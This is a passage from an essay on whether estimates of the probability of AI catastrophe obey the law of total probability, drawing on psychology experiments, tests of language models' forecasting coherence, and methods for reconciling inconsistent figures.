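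The distribution can matter for decisions. The author's analogy is a house with an average 10% chance of fire each year. If the risk is 50% for houses wired by one bad electrician and 1% for the rest, the owner should find out who did the wiring before buying expensive insurance. But another reader pointed out that the same overall risk can be split in many ways, such as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%. The split is useful only if it corresponds to a fact that people could discover or change. The essay's distribution reflects differences of opinion among survey respondents, which may or may not correspond to such a fact.

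### Pooling other people's forecasts

The author also cited work that recommends the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts from different people, which is a separate problem from combining estimates across a partition. The method's defenders say that it beat the arithmetic mean in two large comparisons and that a forecast pooled this way responds to new evidence as a single consistent person's would. But one of them recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, which is what a partition contains.

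Geometric pooling can also break the law when all the forecasters obey it and agree on the weights. For example, the two coherent forecasters from the first section both give a slowdown an even chance. One puts catastrophe at 5% with a slowdown and 40% without, and the other puts it at 0.5% and 4%.

| | With a slowdown | Without a slowdown | Weighted sum | Pooled headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
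| Arithmetic mean | 2.75% | 22% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 14.3% | 7.9% | 7.6% |

The gap is small here, but pooling alone causes it. Someone who prefers the geometric method could pool the conditional estimates and weights first, then calculate the headline figure from them, but the result would depend on the partition they chose.

### Mixing answers from different people

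The random mixing also lowered the essay's estimate, so choosing the arithmetic mean doesn't settle it. Multiplying each respondent's own six answers and then averaging the products gives about 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the artificial forecasts. Missing answers make the comparison slightly inexact, but most of the difference probably arises because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others, and random mixing removes that correlation. The same kind of correlation made the three forecasters' means fail.

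One reader imagined two experts, one who gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and one who gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we instead pick one expert's answer at random for each step, the product averages 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. Both figures follow the law, but they reflect different beliefs about why the experts disagree. The 47% is right for someone who thinks one expert is correct about everything but doesn't know which, and the 2.6% is right for someone who thinks each expert has an even chance of being correct at each step, independently of the other steps.

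The second belief is hard to accept when one expert is more optimistic than another at every step, since a single underlying difference, such as how capable each expects AI to be, could easily explain their disagreement at all six steps. The author called this the strongest argument against the method and thought it might have lowered the result by about half. But the author found that the correlations in the survey mostly involved one step, whether alignment turns out to be easy, and didn't think they overturned the conclusion.

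The 1.6% also depended on a few extreme answers. When the author removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

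## How often do people and language models break the law?

The studies of AI catastrophe estimates described so far cannot show how often people or language models break the law. The Forecasting Research Institute's two studies built consistency into the figures, and the polls and expert surveys collected too few figures from each person to check. The direct tests of the law cover other subjects, such as the weather and share prices, so they are only indirect evidence of how people arrive at a p(doom).

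### Everyday beliefs

In 1960 the psychologist William McGuire suggested that people's belief in a conclusion C should depend on how strongly they believe A and "if A, then C". Ten years later, Wyer and Goldberg pointed out that C might also be true when A is false. Adding that possibility gives the law of total probability for two scenarios, A and not-A.

*Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005) reviews the experiments that followed. Participants rated how likely each statement was from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided by 10 to get probabilities. The weighted sum was typically within five percentage points of the direct estimate of C. The beliefs concerned imaginary genes, events in made-up stories, and events that might really happen.

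One of these experiments also tested how beliefs change. Wyer (1970), in *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change*, gave 49 undergraduates nine hypothetical situations, each described in two parts. The first part made an event seem unlikely, and the second made it seem more likely. The law accurately predicted both the students' estimates of a second, related event and how much those estimates changed. In the slowdown example, the law predicts that someone who raises the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 50%, and keeps the same conditional estimates, will lower the headline figure by 10.5 points.

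Wyer's *Functional measurement methodology applied to a subjective probability model of cognitive functioning* describes a later test with 54 undergraduates. The effect of one belief depended on the size of the others, as it should if people are in effect multiplying them. But in the tests with genes and stories, the experimenter supplied most of the relevant information. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to find this information themselves, and there is far more of it.

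People also give more consistent answers the second time they are asked the same questions. McGuire called this the Socratic effect, because people notice conflicts among their beliefs just from being asked about them. Rosen and Wyer confirmed it in 1972 by asking the same questions twice, a week apart. According to Wyer and Albarracin, later researchers found the effect among Westerners but not among Asians.

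The order of the questions also matters. Henninger and Wyer found the effect only in people who had estimated the conclusion before the premises. Those who started with the premises were already consistent in the first session, perhaps because it is easier to adjust a conclusion to fit premises than to adjust premises to fit a conclusion. Interviewers who ask for p(doom) before the conditional estimates use the order that produced less consistent answers.

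### Close on average, far apart individually

Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, collected all four estimates needed for a full check. They asked 62 computing undergraduates in Dublin about Irish weather and excluded two who had given the same answer to every question. Each student considered five pairs of weather types. For cold and rainy, for example, they estimated the chance that a random day would be cold, that it would be rainy, that it would be cold if it was rainy, and that it would be cold if it was not rainy. Students answered these and six other questions about each pair in random order, on a scale from 0 to 100.

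The students' average weighted sum was within two points of their average direct estimate. But the standard deviation of the gap was about 20 points, so individual students often had large gaps in either direction. A gap of 12.5 points, like the one in the slowdown example, would not have been unusual.

The average errors were much larger when the researchers added up joint probabilities. The students' estimates for "cold and rainy" and "cold and not rainy" should add up to their estimate for "cold", but sums of this kind were 20 to 28 points too high on average. The direct estimate of a joint event was also 10 to 14 points higher than the product of the conditional estimate and its weight.

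So the two lines in the derivation of the law, though mathematically equivalent, gave very different results for the same students' answers. Someone checking a p(doom) should therefore ask for the risk of catastrophe *if* there is a slowdown, not for the chance of "a slowdown and a catastrophe".

### How random errors become a bias

Costello and Watts think people follow the rules of probability but make random errors. In the model they introduced in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a person estimates the chance of a storm by recalling past days and counting the stormy ones, but misreads each day with a small probability d. Suppose 5 out of 100 remembered days were stormy and d is 10%. On average the person correctly counts 4.5 of the stormy days and wrongly adds 9.5 of the calm ones, so the estimate is 14%. In general:

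average estimate = (1 − 2d) × P + d

The errors are random, but they push estimates toward 50%, because a rare event has more chances to be counted by mistake than to be missed.

This explains why the joint probabilities add up to too much. In the model, each event has its own label in memory, including combined events such as "cold and rainy", and the person may misread any label. The estimates for an event's two parts therefore include d twice, while the estimate for the whole event includes it once. With n parts, the total exceeds the estimate for the whole by (n − 1)d. The estimates for an event and its opposite still add up to 100% on average, because their errors cancel.

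The law of total probability still holds on average for a similar reason. To estimate the chance of cold if it is rainy, the person classifies each remembered day as rainy or not, and as cold or not. Some of these classifications are wrong, but every day still falls into exactly one of the four groups. The weighted conditional estimates therefore add up to the overall estimate on average, even though the conditional estimates and the weights are all biased.

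*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that people judge how likely something is by recalling or imagining a few cases, then moderating the result because a few cases are weak evidence. For AI catastrophes, people have to imagine the cases, because there are none to remember. The moderation can be shown with a simpler example. Someone who has seen one throw hit a coconut shouldn't conclude that every throw will hit. In one version of the model, they act as though they had also seen a second hit and a miss, so they estimate the chance of a hit at two in three.

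Suppose someone with this habit imagines eight futures for each question about AI. They count the futures in which the event happens, add 1, and divide by 10. The table shows the average probabilities they would give if their underlying beliefs were coherent.

| | Underlying belief | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a slowdown | 80% | 74% |
| Risk with a slowdown | 5% | 14% |
| Risk without a slowdown | 40% | 42% |
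| Headline figure | 12% | 19.6% |

The weighted sum of the answers is 21.3%, only 1.7 points above the headline answer, so the answers nearly pass the check. But the headline answer is 7.6 points higher than the person's underlying belief. A small gap between the weighted sum and the headline answer therefore doesn't show that someone has reported their beliefs accurately.

The remaining gap arises because, in this model, moderating the answers moves the weighted sum toward the plain average of the two conditional estimates, which is 22.5%, well above 12%. If a slowdown were 50% likely, these two figures would be equal and the gap would disappear.

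Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on 59 participants at the University of Warwick. They chose two pairs of weather types that nearly always occur together, "icy" and "frosty" for unlikely events and "normal" and "typical" for likely ones. For each pair, they checked four combinations of conditional and unconditional estimates that should equal zero. Costello and Watts's model predicts that all of them will average zero. Seven of the eight averages differed reliably from zero, above it for the icy days and below it for the normal ones, as the newer model predicts. The estimates in the Dublin experiment may therefore have agreed closely with the law partly because of the weather types chosen. A pessimist might link a catastrophe and an all-out AI race as closely as participants linked icy and frosty weather.

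### One-off events in the future

An experiment by Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, used questions more like those about AI. They asked 557 people online about 12 pairs of future events. In one pair, the events were that NASA merges with the European Space Agency by 2030 and that humans walk on Mars by 2050. Each participant answered only one of four questions about each pair. Across the pairs, the average answers were:

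| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| First event, such as the merger | 46% |
| First event and second event | 43% |
| First event without the second | 42% |
| Second event, if the first happens | 45% |

The second and third answers should add up to the first, but they come to 85% instead of 46%. The total was too high for all 12 pairs of events. In five pairs, the average probability given for both events together was higher than for the first event alone. Different people answered each question, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to make the total too high all 12 times.

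The conditional answers were more sensible. When asked directly, people gave the second event a 45% chance if the first happened. That is much closer to the 51% obtained by dividing 43% by the inflated total of 85% than to the 93% obtained by dividing 43% by 46%. People seem to judge a conditional probability by comparing the chances of the first event happening with and without the second, without noticing that these add up to more than the chance they gave the first event itself.

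The same researchers ran two laboratory experiments in which the true answers were known. In the first, 45 Princeton students saw sets of 20 colored shapes, each displayed four times for one second. When the chance that a red shape was square was 33%, students estimated 35% on average. They estimated 63% when it was 67% and 82% when it was 89%. The estimates calculated from their joint probabilities were 70%, 93% and 103%, the last of which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%. A second experiment with 45 other students gave similar results.

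These experiments lack some of the figures needed to test the law of total probability, but they support asking for conditional estimates directly, as the Dublin results also suggest.

Tversky and Koehler's support theory is another explanation for why separate parts add up to too much. In this theory, people judge a description of an event by the evidence it brings to mind, so naming specific possibilities usually raises the total. Someone who gives separate probabilities for AI takeover, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and permanent dictatorship may therefore reach a higher total than when asked about catastrophe in general. But listing unlikely examples can lower an estimate, as Zhu and colleagues note, and separate probabilities can also add up to too little. In a study recounted by Zhao and colleagues, one group of Italian students judged the probability that Milan's cathedral was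 taller than Notre-Dame, and another group judged the reverse. The two average probabilities added up to only 72%, although the students knew that the heights differed.

### The disjunction effect

An experiment by Tversky and Shafir (1992) measured choices rather than stated probabilities, but its results resemble a failure of the range test. Students were asked to imagine having just played a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If they had won, 69% would play again, and if they had lost, 59% would. If they didn't yet know the result, only 36% would, which is lower than both other figures. Similarly, more than half of students would buy a cheap vacation after passing an exam, and more than half would after failing it, but only about a third would before learning the result.

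Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. Kühberger and colleagues (2001) did not find the effect with gambles. In a study of 890 participants, Ziano and colleagues (2021) reproduced the vacation result but not the gambling one.

The 36% is the share of people who chose to play, not anyone's probability of an event, and it isn't a weighted average of the other two shares. A person who would play again only after a win can reasonably decline when they don't know whether they won. With shares of 69% and 59%, as few as 28% of the students might have been willing to play whether they had won or lost. It is puzzling that any of them would decline before hearing the result. They might have one reason to play after a win and another after a loss, and so lack a clear reason when they don't know which happened. Someone could make the same mistake when deciding whether to support a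 slowdown, for example, even if all their probabilities obeyed the law.

### Testing language models

Tests of language models are easier to control than tests of people, because researchers can ask a model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers. Paleka and colleagues (2025) developed consistency checks for models that make forecasts, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. They found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

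Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability itself on seven models. The questions came with written evidence from which the model had to infer something unstated. In one, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The model sees how often each source's past reports were correct, and has to judge whether one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful or careless. The correct answers are:

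| | Probability | Chance that the plant closes |
|---|---|---|
| Gazette is careful | 25.8% | 11.4% |
| Gazette is careless | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| Overall | | 30.7% |

Potash asked for the overall probability, each scenario weight and each conditional estimate in separate calls, so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. For the conditional estimates, Potash asked the model to suppose it had learned the scenario from a "completely reliable check". This wording calls for a conditional estimate rather than an imposed-scenario estimate.

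Potash measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but much less near 0% or 100%. Going from 1% to 2% is about the same change as going from 33% to 50%. In the slowdown example, the gap between the headline figure of 10% and the weighted sum of 22.5% is 0.96.

The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, and by half a point or less on a typical question. The difference between those two models was not statistically significant. Both were far more consistent than the Dublin students, but the tasks were so different that the comparison is rough.

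### Separating noise from lasting inconsistency

An average gap cannot show whether a model's judgments conflict or its answers are just noisy. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The gap is probably noise if it changes sign between wordings, but if it stays about the same, the judgments themselves conflict.

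Suppose the three gaps on one question are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. Their average is 0.30, and they vary little, so nearly all of the gap is lasting. If they are −0.30, 0 and 0.30 instead, the average is zero and the model is merely unsteady. Real cases fall somewhere in between, and even an average of three answers still contains some noise. If σ² is the variance between wordings, the variance left in the average is σ²/3. Potash subtracts it:

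(lasting gap)² = average of (mean gap per question)² − σ²/3

If the result is negative, Potash counts the lasting gap as zero.

| Model | Average gap | Lasting gap | Noise between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
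| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The lasting gap can be larger than the average gap because it covers fewer questions and because squaring gives more weight to large errors. DeepSeek, for instance, was almost exactly right on most questions and far off on a few.

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap and similar noise, but Gemini's lasting gap is more than twice as large. Averaging several answers would therefore help GLM more than Gemini. These estimates are rough because they come from 83 cases. Potash could be confident that the lasting gap was above zero only for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was small. The direction of the gaps also varied by question, so no fixed correction would remove them.

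An interviewer could use the same method on people whose estimates change from day to day, such as Christiano, by asking for the full set of figures on three days and checking whether the gap keeps the same sign and roughly the same size. But people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would make noise look like a lasting inconsistency. The Socratic effect could instead shrink a real one.

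### Where the models went wrong

The models rarely broke the law when the evidence stated every probability and the question was a simple calculation. On those questions, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. Replacing the numbers with words such as "usually" and "rare" made little difference for most models when there was only one unknown, such as which of three faults had damaged a pump.

The gaps were much larger when the evidence was verbal and the outcome required several linked claims to be true. The average gap rose to 0.64 for Gemini, 0.80 for Haiku and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Questions about AI catastrophe are more like these, because the evidence is mostly verbal and many of the arguments have several steps. But the correct answers to Potash's questions were all between 10% and 90%, so the results may not apply to forecasters who put the risk at 1% or less.

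Two models also confused observing something with imposing it. One question described 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from the older line, whose batteries generally lasted better. Potash asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly whichever line it came from. The correct answer was 60.5%, but DeepSeek gave 67.35%, the success rate among the batteries that technicians had charged slowly. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging. Both models had given the right figures for each production line, so they had everything they needed to answer correctly. Similarly, someone might know how risky a slowdown would be in easy and hard worlds but, when asked about the risk of imposing one, give the risk in worlds where governments choose it.

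### Are consistent answers more accurate?

Every question in Potash's test had a correct answer, so the gaps could be compared with actual errors. Within each model, larger gaps came with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. Part of this link is unavoidable, because if the direct answer and the weighted sum are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the truth.

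The weighted sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer on only 39% to 49% of questions, depending on the model. Where the two differed widely, the weighted sum was closer in 64% of cases for Gemini but 28% for Haiku. So when someone's headline figure differs from the weighted sum of their own conditional estimates, the headline figure isn't necessarily the one that's wrong.

Some evidence links coherence to accuracy in people as well. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports a positive link, although earlier studies generally found none. The paper uses Zhu and colleagues' model to argue that those null results don't rule out a link.

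Longer reasoning did not make the language models more consistent. The two most consistent models used about 400 and 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek, which came third, used 16,900 and Grok, which came fourth, used 7,200. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also compared each model's answers to different wordings of the same question. Answers to the wording that prompted more reasoning were neither more nor less consistent.

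### Betting against a model's forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by the profit an opponent could guarantee by betting at a model's probabilities. They asked 15 models about the next day's returns on shares, again one question at a time. One set of answers gave a 40% probability that a return would fall in a lower range, 38.33% that it would fall in the range just above, and 81.67% that it would fall in either range. The first two probabilities add up to 78.33%, so an opponent who bet on each range separately and against the combined range would profit whatever happened.

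The profit is per dollar staked, counting bets in either direction. It is also the smallest amount by which each figure must be allowed to move to make them all coherent. In the example, moving each of the three figures by 1.1 points is enough. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones were usually more accurate.

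Some of these questions tested the first line of the law's derivation, in which the joint probabilities add up to the total, though none included conditional estimates. The researchers compared sets of eight questions that included every part of an event with sets of eight that did not. Including every part raised the average profit by 0.1 cents per dollar for questions about two shares and 0.2 cents for questions about two days. A model can therefore look more coherent just because it wasn't asked about every part.

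Most of the further tests used GPT-OSS-120B. When asked each question five times, it gave the same answer every time for 95% of the questions, so averaging repeated answers helped only a little. But repeating a question word for word cannot reveal the kind of noise that Potash found by rewording questions.

Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. The model became less coherent when the person asking mentioned drinking coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%, and even less coherent when they said their gut feeling was about 70%. Some remarks made the profit around ten times as large. Someone who mentions their own estimate when asking a model for its p(doom) could therefore make its answers less consistent, as well as pull them toward that estimate.

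Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but telling it to count those returns itself made its answers less coherent. Adding the company's name or a news headline also made them less coherent. For single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, over three times the figure for the next day. Those questions also asked the model to assume that the company would still be listed, so the longer horizon may not be the only cause of the higher profit.

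When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about the next day in a single request, the inconsistency almost disappeared. A user who asks for a headline figure, conditional estimates and weights in one message may therefore get consistent figures, even if the model would give inconsistent ones when asked for each in a separate conversation.

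## How large a gap counts, and what can be done about it?

People usually state a probability of catastrophe as a round number, so a small gap between the headline figure and the weighted sum may come from rounding alone. Before calling someone inconsistent, a reader should work out how far rounding could have moved each figure.

### Allowing for rounding

In the slowdown example, the 5% risk with a slowdown may stand for anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, the 40% risk without one for 35% to 45%, and the 50% chance of a slowdown for 45% to 55%. The weighted sum is lowest when both risks are at the bottom of their ranges and the safer scenario is as likely as possible:

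0.55 × 2.5% + 0.45 × 35% = 17.1%

It is highest when both risks are at the top and the safer scenario is as unlikely as possible:

0.45 × 7.5% + 0.55 × 45% = 28.1%

A headline figure of 20% therefore passes, even though the stated figures give exactly 22.5%, but one of 10% fails even if the person's actual estimate is 15%.

With more than two scenarios, the weights must still add up to 100%. The lowest sum comes from starting every scenario at its lowest possible weight, then giving the remainder to the safest scenarios first, up to each one's upper limit. Giving the remainder to the most dangerous scenarios first produces the highest sum. Suppose someone gives a slowdown a 30% chance, a race 40% and everything else 30%, with risks of 5%, 50% and 27%. If each weight could be off by up to five points, the weighted sum is between 27% and 32%.

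For two scenarios there is a shortcut. If a and b are the conditional estimates, w is the weight on the first, and δ is how far rounding could have moved each one, then:

tolerance = w δa + (1 − w) δb + |a − b| δw

In the slowdown example, this is 1.25 + 2.5 + 1.75, or 5.5 points. If the headline figure of 10% could also be off by five points, rounding can explain a gap of up to 10.5 points, but the actual gap is 12.5. These limits are generous because they assume every rounding error is in the same direction. If the errors are independent, rounding would typically change the weighted sum by only about two points.

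Figures a reader calculates need the same allowance. Kokotajlo's estimates imply a risk of 73% to 84% without Plan A. If his 70% could mean anything from 65% to 75%, and his 15% anything from 12.5% to 17.5%, the implied risk could be anywhere from 67.5% to 91%.

Knowing how someone rounds is better than guessing. Alexander says he rounds to 20%, apparently to the nearest ten, so his actual estimate could be anywhere from 15% to 25%. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) set a tolerance in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, a study of how to combine forecasts. They counted sets of answers within 0.01 of coherence as coherent, because participants could only answer to a limited precision.

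### Percentage points or log-odds

A gap of one percentage point matters little between 50% and 51%, but between 1% and 2% it doubles the risk. The difference shows up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which change by 0.04 from 50% to 51% and by 0.70 from 1% to 2%. Whether a set of estimates counts as consistent can therefore depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log-odds.

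| Headline figure | Weighted sum | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 2.31 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 22.5% | 12.5 | 0.96 |
| 45% | 55% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 90% | 9 | 2.40 |

Only the first two rows pass if a reader tolerates gaps of up to five percentage points, and only the fourth passes if the limit is 0.5 in log-odds. The first person's conditional estimates imply ten times the risk in their headline figure, and the last person's imply ten times the chance of survival. It is hard to explain either difference by rounding.

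Percentage points are still the right unit for some purposes, such as deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk. With about eight billion people alive, a one-point rise in extinction risk means 80 million more expected deaths, whether the risk rises from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 51%. For finding inconsistencies, log-odds are safer when the figures are below about 5% or above about 95%.

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so anyone using them has to limit how extreme a probability can be. Potash counted probabilities below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%, which was reasonable for a test whose correct answers were all between 10% and 90%. The same limits would erase the gap in the first row of the table, so a check on superforecasters' estimates needs much wider ones.

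### The nearest coherent figures

Suppose someone puts the risk at 30% in one scenario and 60% in the other, thinks both equally likely, and gives a headline figure of 20%. The weighted sum is 45%, so the gap is 25 points. They could close it in several ways:

- raise the headline figure to 45%;
- lower both conditional estimates by 25 points, to 5% and 35%;
- lower the 60% to 10%, which would make the second scenario the safer one.

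Changing only the weight cannot make the estimates consistent, because 20% is below both conditional estimates and so fails the range test. A new weight could help only if another number changed too. For example, the person could give the first scenario an 80% chance and lower its risk to 10%. Lowering the 30% alone would not work either, because it would have to fall to −20%.

Another approach is to change every figure a little, moving to the coherent set closest to the original. Hess and Levine proved that, for a broad class of distance measures on unconditional probabilities, there is exactly one closest set. The distance to that set also gives a single measure of incoherence, however many figures someone has stated.

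If we keep the weights equal and minimize the total squared change in the other three figures, the risks become 21.7% and 51.7%, and the headline figure becomes 36.7%. The headline figure moves twice as far as each conditional estimate because a conditional estimate has half as much effect on the gap. Letting the weight change too makes little difference. The weight rises to 55%, and the headline figure becomes 35.6%.

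| Method | First scenario | Second scenario | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Smallest squared change | 21.7% | 51.7% | 36.7% |
| Smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence | 22.2% | 50.0% | 36.1% |
| Smallest squared change in joint probabilities | 13.3% | 43.3% | 28.3% |

The second method uses the divergence that Rosenberg and colleagues used to score cruxes, and here it gives almost the same answer. The method in the last row gives quite different results. It starts from the joint probabilities, 15% for "first scenario and catastrophe" and 30% for "second scenario and catastrophe". These should add up to the headline figure, so the method adjusts all three numbers by the same amount, 8.3 points, to make them consistent. Dividing the new joint probabilities by the 50% weights gives the conditional estimates in the table.

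Only the last row is guaranteed a lower penalty whatever happens, because that theorem is about unconditional probabilities. Its total squared error is 0.021 lower than the original's in every outcome. The set with the smallest squared change in the stated figures can do worse than the original, with a penalty of 0.18 instead of 0.13 if the first scenario happens without a catastrophe.

So the repaired headline figure could be 28% or 37%, depending on how we write down the same opinions. Hess and Levine discuss a similar problem in merging several experts' forecasts. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of clouds has already implied a 30% chance of sun. Stating the 30% as well should make no difference, but it can change the merged forecast if the method uses a simple distance measure.

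### Which figure should give way?

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that probability theory requires people to remove an inconsistency but gives no method for doing so. He thought people resolve it by giving up the opinions they feel unsure of, but he had no way to make that idea precise.

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, tried to supply one. They compare the person to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit the laws of geometry. Every measurement contains some error, and the surveyor can use those laws to reduce it. They similarly suppose that a person has coherent underlying opinions and gives answers that equal those opinions plus random errors.

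In their main example, someone gives a 70% chance of a major US energy crisis in the next decade. The same person puts the chance at 50% if new methods of using solar energy are developed and 80% if they aren't, and thinks both equally likely. The weighted sum is 65%. If the errors in the three estimates are independent and equally large, the errors in the two conditional estimates partly cancel, so the weighted sum has half the variance of the direct figure. It therefore deserves twice as much weight, and the reconciled figure is 67%. In general, for a headline figure h and a weighted sum S:

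reconciled figure = h + (S − h) / (1 + w² + (1 − w)²)

This is the same as finding the smallest squared change with fixed weights, so it gives 36.7% in the earlier example. In the slowdown example, it raises the headline figure from 10% to 18.3%. If the weight is as uncertain as the other figures, we add (a − b)² to the denominator, which gives 17.7%.

Treating the errors as independent is a strong assumption. If they are independent, reconciliation triples the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the energy estimate. When Lindley and colleagues assumed correlations of 0.5 between the errors, precision rose by only 50%. Errors about AI are probably correlated. Someone who overestimates how fast AI will improve may overstate the risk with a slowdown, the risk without one and the overall risk, and no average of the three estimates would remove that mistake.

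Following Savage's suggestion, Lindley and colleagues asked people for a range around each figure and let the figures with wider ranges move further. They also tried different scales for measuring the changes. One man estimated the chances that he would eventually die of cancer, heart disease, stroke, another natural cause or an unnatural one. His answers totalled only 83%, which they suggest may be because the subject was unpleasant. When changes were measured in percentage points, bringing the total to 100% added 3.4 points to each answer. When they were measured in log-odds, some answers rose by as much as six points and others by only one, because this method is based on the assumption that people make smaller errors near 0% and 100%.

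They also describe a second approach, in which an outside investigator treats the person's answers as evidence. Suppose someone gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening. The first approach puts the probability of the event at about 65%. But an investigator who thinks this person tends to give high probabilities to things that turn out to be true might reasonably raise it to 77%. That requires knowing roughly how accurate the person's past forecasts were, and nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes.

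Both approaches assume the gap comes from error. But if the headline figure is for extinction and the conditional estimates are for takeover, the reconciled figure estimates the probability of neither. A gap of 25 points is more likely to come from a misunderstanding of that sort, or from a real conflict in someone's views, than from random error. Lindley and colleagues consider the objection that people could simply resolve their own inconsistencies. They agree that this would often work, but think a model helps to show what information is needed. For a published p(doom), asking the forecaster is clearly better when possible.

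### Is the weighted sum more accurate than the direct figure?

Decision analysts often break a question into parts because they expect people to judge the parts better than the whole. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived how the random error in the combined estimate depends on the errors in its parts. Lindley and colleagues' approximation shows how this works with two scenarios. If all the answers are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the variance of the weighted sum, as a multiple of the variance of a direct answer, is:

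w² + (1 − w)² + (a − b)²

This is below 1, so that splitting the question reduces the error, only if (a − b)² is less than 2w(1 − w).

| Weight on the likelier scenario | Splitting helps if the two risks differ by less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 71 points |
| 80% | 57 points |
| 90% | 42 points |
| 95% | 31 points |

Splitting therefore works best when the scenarios are about equally likely. It works less well when the risk differs enormously between them, because an error in the weight then matters almost as much as an error in the headline figure. Someone who puts catastrophe at 3% if alignment is solved and 95% if it isn't, and gives a solution an even chance, gets a noisier answer by combining these estimates than by estimating the total directly. The parts must also be no harder to judge than the whole. In the slowdown example, if the conditional estimates had twice the error of a direct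 answer, the weighted sum would be about 1.4 times as noisy, even if the weight were known exactly.

Experiments give mixed support for splitting an estimate into conditional parts. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, both directly and through conditional probabilities. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire. Combining the parts seems to have averaged out random errors and made the answers less extreme.

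Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, found no such advantage. They asked 107 engineering undergraduates about themselves, such as whether they and their mothers had blue eyes. Another 58 students, paid according to their accuracy, then estimated the proportions. Some estimated how many of the mothers had blue eyes, and how common blue eyes were among undergraduates whose mothers had them and among those whose mothers didn't. Others did the reverse, starting from the undergraduates' eyes. Burns and Pearl could then use each group's estimates to calculate its implied answers to the other group's questions.

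The calculated estimates were about as accurate as the direct ones. For conditional probabilities, only nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and the calculated estimate was better in five of them. Burns and Pearl warn that breaking a judgment into unnatural questions may produce worse answers than judging directly. They also cite an earlier study in which people estimated quantities such as the weight of tobacco processed in the US in a year. In that study, breaking the question down helped most when people knew almost nothing about the answer.

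Tests of automated systems are also inconclusive. In Potash's test, the weighted sum was closer to the truth on fewer than half of the questions. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) found that rebuilding predictions from their parts made one system, Laya, more accurate and another, Jev, less accurate.

For AI catastrophe, splitting should help when it reminds people of futures they had forgotten, or when they know more about the parts than about the total. A specialist in arms control may have well-founded views on whether governments will agree to a slowdown but only a vague sense of the overall risk. Splitting adds error when the scenario is vague or the person has never thought about it. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which trains language models to make forecasts, advises them that "a guess run through a formula is still a guess". It recommends treating a calculated result as one more piece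 of evidence, which seems right for people too.

### Giving consistent forecasters more weight

When several people have made forecasts, a reader could leave the figures unchanged and give more weight to the people whose figures are consistent with one another. Karvetski and colleagues tested this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They gave 58 students four related statements on each of 60 topics and asked how likely each statement was to be true. On one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Replacing each student's answers with the nearest consistent set, and then giving more weight to students whose original answers were more consistent, improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

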